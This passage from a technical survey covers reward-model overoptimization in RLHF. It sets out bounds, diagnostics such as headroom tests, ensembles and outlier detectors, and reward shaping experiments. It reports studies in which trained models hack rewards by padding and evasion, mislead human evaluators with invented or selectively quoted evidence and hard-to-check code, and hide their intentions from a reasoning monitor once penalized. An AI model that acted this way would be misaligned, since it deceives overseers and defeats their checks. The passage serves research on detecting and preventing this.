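Like a gold reward, a rising win rate against a stronger opponent may reflect differences that matter little to readers or aren't improvements at all. On the newer version of *AlpacaEval*, instructing the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64%. Using a stronger opponent therefore removes one explanation for a plateau but doesn't correct the judge's biases.

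### Too little information in the comparisons

A reward model can also reach the limit of what its training data could teach it. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data in their 2022 experiments but found no clean law for its effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one from a simple model. Their upper limit on the average gain in true value over the reference policy is

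σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true value across responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response would be a suitable answer to the prompt. This probability roughly measures how much comparisons collected for one prompt help with another.

The smaller of the two terms inside the braces sets the limit. When K is smaller, the formula reduces to σ√(2K), the limit for a perfect reward described earlier. To prove that part, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality from information theory. For normally distributed rewards and any positive number t, it gives

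gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. In the model, the true values of responses are independent, so the data provide no information about a response that nobody compared, and its expected value is average. Any gain must therefore come from the compared responses. Even if the comparisons identified the best suitable response without error, the expected gain could not exceed σ√(2 log(2pM)), the bound for the best of about 2pM random draws. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

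With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data limit the gain to 4.2, and this limit is tighter than the KL limit once the KL divergence exceeds 8.7 nats. Beyond that point, moving the policy further cannot raise the maximum gain and may expose the policy to more of the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise scaling K with log(pM).

A good choice of comparisons can come close to the upper limit given by the formula. With M comparisons, one can pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their complete order. If K is large enough, the best suitable response among them gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(p√(2M))), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit for large datasets. The same rate holds when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, though it may take more comparisons to appear.

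The main consequence is that additional data brings slowly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of gold reward. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and applied best-of-n. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

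For the smallest proxies, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Because of the constant a, the measured gains need not grow by a factor of exactly 1.4 over the 500-fold range.

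The experiment supports slow growth more strongly than the precise formula. For the smallest proxies, a + b log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the predicted curve. The larger proxies supported the square root more clearly when the labels were noise-free.

The dataset also grew only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from 2 prompts at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest. The gains may come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons. The test prompts did not appear in the training data, so a proxy had to generalize to choose well among their responses, and the theory represents generalization only crudely, through p. The agreement therefore doesn't establish that the limit arises as the proof describes.

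A policy that reaches this limit has not saturated, because better responses exist and would be worth having. Whether the limit counts as decoupling depends on how the reward model scores responses it cannot tell apart.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, correct answers are worth between 0.6 and 1 with an average of 0.8, and incorrect ones are worth nothing. The preference data were enough for the reward model to learn which answers are correct, but not which correct answers are better. An ideal reward model would give every correct answer its expected value, 0.8. As n grows, best-of-n would then raise the proxy reward and the average true value together until both level off at 0.8. Aouad and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If each response's score is its expected true value given the data, average proxy reward equals average true value for every policy that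 relies on the same data.

When such a reward model runs out of information, the result looks like a stall, even though the optimizer is working properly. Best-of-n helps tell the two apart. It can still raise true value when a reward model ranks the answers correctly but scores them too close together, but not when the reward model has no information about which answer is better.

Ordinary reward models give correct answers different scores because of accidents in the training data, such as a phrase that happened to appear in several preferred responses. Optimization then selects the answers whose scores are most inflated by these errors. The proxy reward rises past 0.8 while true value stays at 0.8. This meets the definition of decoupling, but it is mild because the errors do no harm.

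The shortage of information is therefore better described as a possible cause of decoupling than as a third failure. A separate name would be justified only if a reward model's scores stopped rising when its information ran out.

A developer can look for this cause by training reward models on datasets of different sizes and comparing the peak true value each one reaches. The peak should stay about the same across the larger datasets if value has saturated, and keep rising with the amount of data if information is the limit. The sizes need to differ greatly, because halving a dataset of 300,000 comparisons lowers √(log M) by less than 3%, while cutting the dataset to 3,000 lowers √(log M) by about 20%.

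New comparisons may still be worth collecting despite the slow growth. The bound assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about their value, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Comparisons between the current policy's highest-scoring responses may be far more useful than the same number of comparisons between random ones, because they provide information where the reward model lacks it.

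## Testing the outputs of the optimized model

A plateau in true value can occur with either saturation or decoupling, but the optimized model's responses can provide more evidence about which has happened. The most informative tests collect new judgments of these responses from people, or from an automated judge that developers have good reason to trust. Evidence from other reward models and from the policy's internal states is easier to get but supports weaker conclusions.

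### How much better the choice could have been

Suppose a developer draws 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts. For each prompt, the developer takes the response the reward model scores highest, and a panel of judges who haven't seen the scores picks its favourite. A second panel then rates both responses without knowing how each was chosen. The average difference between the ratings estimates the headroom, the gain still available from a better choice.

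The second panel is necessary because judges make errors, and the response a panel likes best is often one that it happened to overrate. Suppose all 16 responses are equally good, and each rating has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest rating will then be about 1.77 above the average. A developer who used the same ratings to choose a response and measure its value would report a headroom of about 1.77 when the real headroom is zero. Having a second panel rate the chosen response removes this bias.

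The first panel's rating errors can still lead it to choose a response that isn't the best. If true value and each judge's rating error both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses lies 1.77 above the mean on average, but the one a single judge rates highest lies only 1.25 above. Averaging the ratings of four judges raises that to 1.58. The test therefore tends to underestimate headroom, and with a careless first panel it can show none when some remains.

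Headroom is how much better the judges' pick from a pool of responses is than the reward model's. It is small when value has saturated, because many responses in the pool are about as useful as any response could be. If the reward has decoupled, the pool may still contain much better responses that the reward model scores lower. Headroom that widens as optimization gets stronger is therefore a sign of decoupling, but it has to be corrected for ordinary noise. If the reward has independent normal errors as large as the variation in true value, headroom grows from 0.42 standard deviations at n = 8 to 0.61 at n = 32, even though true value is still rising.

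The correction is to divide the gain of the reward model's pick over a random response by the gain of a perfect selector's pick. With the normal errors, this share is 71% at every n. In Wahi's example with five possible responses, it falls from 76% at n = 8 to 31% at n = 32 because the reward model increasingly picks responses that it overrates.

The result also depends on which responses are in the pool. After long reinforcement learning, a policy may write 16 nearly identical padded answers, so even a good selector could do little better than a bad one. A developer can avoid this by mixing responses from the current policy with responses from a checkpoint before the plateau. If the reward model picks the newer responses while the judges pick the older ones, the reward has decoupled. Headroom is also zero when all 16 answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, even though a correct answer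 would be much better. Adding a strong answer from an expert or a better model shows that this improvement is possible.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made a related comparison using reward models instead of judges. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when one was used to select the best of n responses, reward models from other pretraining seeds gave the selected response a clearly lower score than it did. This gap remained in the larger models. On two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

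The selection effect that makes a second panel necessary also causes part of this gap. The experiment shows that reward models give too high a score to the outputs they select, but it doesn't measure how much better a different output would have been for a reader.

### Whether judges still follow the score

The first panel needs 19,200 ratings to cover 300 prompts with four judges per response. Comparing pairs takes less work and shows where on the reward scale the score stops predicting people's choices. The developer sorts responses into bands by proxy reward, draws pairs from the same prompt and band, and asks judges which response they prefer.

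Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models predicted human choices less accurately when both responses scored highly. They attribute this to a combination of three causes: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

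Agreement can drop sharply among top-scoring responses because their scores are similar, even if the reward model is just as reliable there. Suppose that true value and error are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. The higher-scoring response is better in 75% of random pairs, but in only about 59% of pairs from the top-scoring 1%. Among pairs whose scores differ by exactly 1, the higher-scoring response is better 69% of the time in every score band, so agreement at a fixed score difference is the quantity to track.

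A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts that judges will choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of pairs with a one-point difference. With 400 such pairs per band, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a drop to 60% would be easy to detect. The results for the highest band suggest different explanations:

| Judges' choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They prefer the higher-scoring response and consider the difference important | True value is still rising, and the measure that went flat may be at fault |
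| They prefer the higher-scoring response but consider the difference trivial | Saturation |
| They have no clear preference | Saturation, or decoupling through harmless features |
| They prefer the lower-scoring response | Decoupling through harmful features |

Judges have to report how much better one response is than the other, because nearly everyone may prefer a response that is only slightly better, as with the misspelt word. When judges have no clear preference, an expert can improve some of the high-scoring responses by hand, for instance by correcting an error or adding a missing fact. If judges clearly value the improvements, quality still matters at this level, and the score differences between the original responses must come from something other than quality. If they don't, saturation is more likely.

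Experiments by Bai and colleagues show why a drop in accuracy at high scores shouldn't automatically count as saturation. Their final reward model matched crowdworkers' preferences on 74% of test comparisons collected with their earliest assistant, 70% of those collected with best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those collected with policies trained by reinforcement learning. They interpreted the decline as evidence that better responses are harder to tell apart.

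They then trained two policies with equal amounts of preference data. One policy's reward model learned only from comparisons of the earliest assistant's responses, and the other's learned from an even mixture of all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture. People evidently still cared about some differences among good responses, and a reward model could learn them from suitable data.

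### Correlation and the regret gap

A developer who has true rewards for a stream of training responses can also track how closely the proxy follows them. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use two measures. One is a rolling correlation:

GDM(t) = correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a recent window of responses.

GDM stands for Goodhart Divergence Metric. The other measure is the regret gap,

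RG(t) = [P(t) − P(0)] − α × [T(t) − T(0)],

where P and T are smoothed averages of the proxy and true rewards. The constant α is the covariance of P and T divided by the variance of T during the first tenth of training. It converts true reward into units of proxy reward, on the assumption that the two rise together during that period.

Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model, and it rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. At the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097, which Sahoo and Shenk interpret as decoupling.

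The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the model answered far fewer questions correctly. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0. On 320 test questions, correct answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2% and wrong answers from 40.0% to 3.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer. These drops largely offset each other, so the average true reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, so the researchers can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of space. The study covers one model and one training run.

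In this case other evidence supports the diagnosis, but a low correlation does not establish decoupling by itself. Let the proxy reward S have a standard deviation of 0.5 within the window, and let true value be

V = 1 − exp(−S) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A higher S always brings a higher V on average, so nothing has decoupled. If the curve is nearly straight across the window, with slope b, the correlation is approximately

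0.5b/√((0.5b)² + 0.1²).

The slope is exp(−S). It falls from 0.61 when S averages 0.5 to 0.018 when S averages 4, and the correlation falls from about 0.95 to about 0.09. An exact calculation with normally distributed S gives correlations of 0.91 and 0.10. The correlation falls because the useful variation shrinks while the noise stays the same.

The regret gap fails in the same way. If S rises from 0 to 0.5 during the warm-up period, value rises from 0 to 0.39 and α is about 1.27. When S reaches 4, value is 0.98 and the regret gap is about 2.75, more than twice the final gap in the legal experiment.

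Correlation also depends on how varied the responses are. If the policy becomes more uniform and the standard deviation of S drops from 0.5 to 0.1 around an average of 0.5, the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.52 even though the slope is the same. Pooling prompts can distort the correlation further because each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant, so it is safer to calculate it separately for each prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using the correlation on the reference policy's responses. That correlation doesn't drift during training, but it also can't track what happens later.

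Headroom, the amount of value a better selector could add, can distinguish saturation from a decoupled signal when correlation can't. When S averages 4 in the example, value is already 0.98 out of a possible 1, so even a perfect selector could add only about 0.02. A decoupled run could have the same correlation but an average value of only 0.4. If the pool contained good responses, a better selector could then add up to 0.6.

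Sahoo and Shenk also tested a diagnostic that did not use true rewards. Their Confidence Theater Score was supposed to detect responses that merely look professional, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. Before training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, almost every response scored near 0.99, so the diagnostic could no longer distinguish between them. They conclude that a diagnostic must not share its features with the proxy it monitors.

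### What other reward models can detect

A second reward model can reveal some errors without new human judgments. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized policies against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later, at higher rewards, the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence.

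The method works because each half of the data contains its own accidental patterns. A policy can exploit the patterns that the first model learned, but the second model, trained on the other half, is unlikely to reward them. If both halves lead to the same error, the second model will reward it too, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models may fail together.

Suppose two reward models each score a response as its true value plus two errors, one that both models share and one of the model's own. True value has variance 1, each error has variance 0.5, and all of these quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses that the first model scores at 4, the second model's average score is 3 and the average true value is 2. The first model's score is therefore inflated by 2 on average, but the gap between the two models' scores is only 1, so comparing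 them reveals half of the inflation. If the models shared all of their errors, the comparison would reveal none of it. Some gap is expected even without decoupling, so a gap that grows faster than the first model's score is better evidence of decoupling than the gap itself.

An ensemble extends the idea to several reward models and uses their disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

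- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

If four models give a response 3 points and one gives it 8, the mean is 4, the lowest score is 3, and the penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 2. If all five mistakenly give it 8, every method returns 8.

Coste and colleagues labeled the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in one version flipped 25% of the labels. Gold reward did not decline under best-of-n, for n up to 12,500, when they used the ensemble's lowest score or its mean score minus a penalty for disagreement. It did decline when they used the mean alone and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest and penalized scores reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

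These results suggest that the models' errors differed enough for disagreement to expose them. This is easier to achieve when a gold reward model provides the labels, because the flipped labels are random and the gold reward is defined as the true value. Human annotators can share a preference for a superficial feature, and every model trained on their choices may then learn it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and their results were less encouraging. As reinforcement learning progressed on a summarization task, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when they came from different pretrainings. Their disagreement was therefore a sign that the policy was producing outputs whose scores were unreliable. Ensembles also chose better summaries. With the largest reward models, an ensemble from different pretrainings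 won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, against 85.3% for the average single model, as judged by a larger reward model.

Every reward model in the ensemble still overrated some shortcuts. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After optimization against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses did. In the summarization task, both the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the source doubled. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers explain that models trained on the same data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses differ greatly from that data.

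In that study, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons detected less reward hacking than a general language model not trained on them. Retraining on the same data with a new seed is therefore a weak check, and changing the pretraining makes it only somewhat stronger. New annotators and a different kind of judge can reveal errors that come from the data.

### Signs inside the models

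Other methods look for unusual internal states. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as a way to learn more about the direction of a policy's change, which the KL divergence can't show.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model built around an information bottleneck. The model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and training rewards it for keeping information that helps predict people's preferences and penalizes it for keeping the rest. The researchers then measure how far the optimized policy's responses lie from the starting model's responses in this compressed space.

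The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a response lies from the starting model's average, relative to how much that model's responses vary in each direction. Suppose the compressed representation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the average along the first coordinate has a distance of 1, while a response 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4. If the starting distribution is normal, only 1% of its responses should have a distance above 3.03, so the second response counts as an outlier. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses beyond such a threshold.

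Across four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking tended to be outliers. MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. A standard reward model's internal space did not reliably separate the hacked responses from the others, so developers can't assume the test will work with an existing reward model.

GPT-4 used a list of known problems, including excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds familiar kinds of hacking, but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. An outlier is a response unlike those of the starting model, so the method could flag an excellent answer of a new kind and miss flattery that was already common at the start. If InfoRM has learned to treat a superficial feature as part of human preference, the compressed space will preserve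 that mistake.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the policy's internal states. It defines the energy of a state as the sum of the absolute values of its components. Energy loss is the energy entering a layer minus the energy leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. If a token's state enters the final layer as (3, −2) and leaves as (1, −1), the loss for that token is 5 − 2 = 3.

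Energy loss in the final layer grew during reinforcement learning in all the models tested, and it grew more for responses that GPT-4 classified as hacked. The researchers argue that a large energy loss means the response depends less on the prompt, as when a policy gives the same cautious reply to many questions. Consistent with this, they found that knowing the context helped less in predicting a response when its energy loss was larger. Measuring energy loss takes little extra compute because it uses only activations that the model already computes.

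The theoretical support is weaker. The paper proves an upper limit on the information that prompts and responses share:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + a)²]/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²).

Here ΔE is the energy loss, σ is a positive constant, and a is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. More energy loss lowers this upper limit only while ΔE is below −a, and the researchers leave its effect beyond that point open. But if the averages are taken over the same responses, −a is the average energy loss. The expectation is then the variance of ΔE, so increasing every response's loss by the same amount would not change the limit. Lowering the limit also does not necessarily reduce the actual dependence on the prompt.

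Energy loss also rises during successful training, so a developer has to decide how large a rise to treat as a problem. The measure may also miss shortcuts that depend closely on the prompt, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user has just expressed, because such a response makes full use of the context.

Hidden-state similarity is a newer candidate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses. The states were more similar when both responses had the same human preference label than when their labels differed, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar states also received more similar rewards.

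One could in principle look for responses with similar internal states but very different rewards, or check whether the relation between states and rewards weakens during training. Huang and colleagues did not test either method as a detector. They fed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and updated part of the reward model during training, which raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Each update used the reward model's highest-scoring response as the winner and its lowest-scoring one as the loser. The updates used no new human labels, so if the reward model and the policy both favour padding, nothing in this procedure would correct them.

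All of these signs also become less reliable once training optimizes against them. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe experiments in which a monitor that read a model's written reasoning detected reward hacking well at first. When training began to penalize what the monitor found, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep exploiting the task. Developers who use a measure as a penalty should not also use it as their main evidence that the penalty worked.

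### Why a quiet sign does not establish saturation

Disagreement between reward models, or a sudden rise in outliers, is evidence that something other than quality may be raising the score. If neither appears, the policy may not be exploiting the reward model, or it may be exploiting an error that all the models share.

Suppose a developer considers saturation and decoupling equally likely. If a sign appears in 70% of decoupled runs and 10% of saturated ones, seeing it raises the probability of decoupling to 88%, and not seeing it raises the probability of saturation to 75%. Now suppose the models share most of their errors, so that the sign appears in only 20% of decoupled runs. Its absence then raises the probability of saturation only to 53%. The developer has no good way to know which case applies without human judgments.

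A more basic difficulty is that saturation also depends on v, the relation between quality and its value to the reader. Even if five reward models all showed a rise in quality, and every response looked normal inside the policy, this would not show whether the rise mattered to anyone. Showing that requires evidence about what people value or how well they do with the responses.

### When the judges are misled

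People can share a reward model's errors too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

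For the questions, the researchers trained against two learned reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general chat preferences. For programming, they based the reward on whether the program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but people's approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points.

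| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

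Judges like these would pick the same persuasive answer as the reward model in the headroom test, so headroom would look small. They would also prefer the higher-scoring response in the comparison by reward band, even when it was wrong. Adding a second panel with the same weaknesses would not help, because a second panel corrects only for errors that the panels make independently.

A developer can check for the problem by including questions with known answers and comparing the judges' error rates on responses from the starting and optimized models. If the judges make many more errors on the optimized model, their ratings don't fairly measure its progress. Giving the judges more time may help. In the question-answering experiment, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read the same kind of passages without a time limit.

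## What bounded and concave rewards change

Reward shaping takes much less time and money than collecting reliable human judgments, since a developer only has to pass the proxy reward through a function that levels off and then train again. A reward that levels off can help when value has saturated and the raw score doesn't reflect it, but it can also help when the signal has decoupled or when the training algorithm works poorly with large numbers. A better result from the new run is therefore not enough to show that value had saturated.

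### Four shapes

Clipping replaces scores above a ceiling with the ceiling and scores below a floor with the floor. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, which puts the results between 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid and sigmoid can be applied to a response's score minus the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The log-sigmoid, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derived from a definition of good responses, has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference.

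The slope of each function tells us how much a policy gains from one more point of raw score:

| Function | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to between −2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-max, with scores from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Min-max scaling bounds the reward but is linear, so it does not represent diminishing value. Dividing the reward by 20 and leaving the KL penalty unchanged gives the same optimal policy as keeping the raw reward and multiplying the penalty by 20.

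The sigmoid is concave only above the reference. Below it, the sigmoid is convex, and improving a very bad answer adds almost no reward. Raising a response from 6 points below the reference to 3 points below adds 2.95 under the log-sigmoid and 0.045 under the sigmoid. If value has diminishing returns, the worst answers are most worth improving, so the log-sigmoid better matches a value that saturates.

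### Rankings within a prompt

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change the order of the responses to a prompt, so best-of-n still picks the same one. In Wahi's example with five possible responses, best-of-n on the raw score lowered true value to 0.10 at n = 1,000. Using the sigmoid or log-sigmoid of that score would give the same result.

Clipping can change the result because it creates ties. Suppose we cap the scores in that example at 0.80. The good response c then ties with the overrated responses d and e. If we break ties at random, the average true value approaches 0.79 as n grows, which is better than the peak of 0.68 without a cap. But this cap works only because we know where the reward model stops being reliable. With a cap of 0.95, e would still have the highest score and nothing would improve.

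### How hard the reward pushes

Shaping matters in reinforcement learning because the size of the reward affects the policy as well as the order of the scores. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β). Take β = 0.1 and compare two responses to the same prompt. The table gives the factor by which training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other:

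| Chances of beating the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 15 million | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 15 million | 9.8 million | 1.5 |

For the first pair, the sigmoid gives exp((0.99 − 0.95)/0.1), or about 1.5. The raw scores give the odds ratio, about 5.2, raised to the tenth power. The two shaped rewards separate good responses almost equally but differ in how strongly they separate bad ones.

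A reward between 0 and 1 also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The optimal policy maximizes average reward minus β × KL. The reference policy scores at least 0 on this objective, because its KL divergence is zero and its average reward is at least 0. The optimal policy must score at least as high, and its average reward is at most 1, so its KL divergence is at most 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove a looser limit for methods that apply the reward at every token. Their limit is the number of tokens divided by β, or 1,280 nats for a 128-token response at the same β.

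Even the tighter limit may be too loose to prevent harm. Wahi's scores already lie between 0 and 1, yet the optimal policy's average true value falls from 0.62 at β = 0.1 to 0.14 at β = 0.02, below its starting level of 0.31. A policy that always gives the worst response has a KL divergence of only log 200, or 5.3 nats, because that response appears once in 200 draws. The limit excludes this policy only when β is above about 0.19.

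Wang, Lin and colleagues also asked which reward between 0 and a bound B is best when the original reward correctly measures what users want. Raising the reward of a response increases expected value if that response is better than the policy's average, and decreases it otherwise. The best reward is therefore a step function that gives B to every response whose value is above the resulting policy's average and 0 to every other response.

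In this model, a step function is the optimal reward even if value rises in a straight line, because it makes the most of a limited range of rewards. This weakens the argument that a gradual curve is best because value levels off. Wang, Lin and colleagues still recommend a sigmoid in practice, since a small error near the threshold can flip a step reward from 0 to B.

### The PAR experiments

Fu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of these shapes. They propose that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), applies the sigmoid to the difference between the response's score and that of a reference response. By default it averages the result over ten reference responses from the starting model, although one was enough.

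They trained Google's Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model started from the same base model and predicted about 70% of test preferences correctly. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. PPO then reinforces choices that do better than the critic predicted.

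After each policy had trained for one pass over the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. It also scored two-turn conversations from the benchmark MT-Bench out of 10.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
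| Clipping | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardization | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Fu and colleagues set the floor and ceiling for clipping one standard deviation from the running average of the scores, so the ceiling probably rises as the policy's scores rise. This may explain why clipping, which bounds the reward, seems to contradict the first principle. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score did reduce reward hacking.

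A bounded curve can also fail if it is steep in the wrong place. One variant, sigmoid(3(x − 3)), is almost flat at the reference score and steepest 3 points above it. The policy trained on it learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. Versions of the sigmoid without a reference score also did worse than PAR.

The table compares policies at the end of training, after the raw-reward policy had collapsed, not at their best checkpoints. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. When they trained for a second pass, win rates declined with min-max scaling but stayed fairly stable with PAR.

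### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and raw rewards on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. When trained with PPO on raw rewards, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B first hacked the reward and then collapsed, and the proxy reward fell too. PAR prevented both collapses. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward, and PAR made little difference. The researchers suspect that this model's earlier training on reasoning had made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

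In a small human check, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons between PAR-trained policies and reference responses. They preferred the policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%. Each agreed with the judge on about 75% of examples, and they agreed with each other on 78%. This supports the judge's overall estimate for PAR but doesn't test the difference between PAR and raw rewards, because the sample contained no responses from raw-reward training.

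The effect was smaller under GRPO, which needs no critic. For both Gemma models, the raw and shaped runs were similar. With Llama, the win rate under raw rewards fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward rose. The two also diverged under PAR, but the win rate ended near 62%. With Qwen, the final win rate was slightly higher under raw rewards (about 84%) than under PAR (about 81%).

In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) independently tested PAR under GRPO as a baseline for their own method. On dialogue, PAR raised the judge's average score from 0.835 to 0.849 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for a 4-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, accuracy changed from 39.8% to 39.3% for the smaller model and from 54.8% to 55.0% for the larger.

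We should expect the mathematics result because the reward was either 0 or 1, and an increasing function only replaces those two values with two others. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the same numbers for either pair. The small differences in accuracy are therefore probably chance variation between runs.

### Why shaping helped

Training on the raw reward made the win rate fall almost to zero. When one user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compare, a raw-reward policy praised the Caribbean's beaches and resorts and never gave the comparison. This decline is hard to explain if PAR worked because it matched a saturating value. The raw reward's main fault would then have been overstating small improvements, so training on it would have wasted effort but should not have made the answers worse.

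Saturation also poorly explains how the methods ranked. Min-max scaling is linear, yet it did nearly as well as PAR. The log-sigmoid levels off for good responses, like the sigmoid, but did much worse. That second comparison is confounded, because Fu and colleagues centred the log-sigmoid on the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so it levelled off later.

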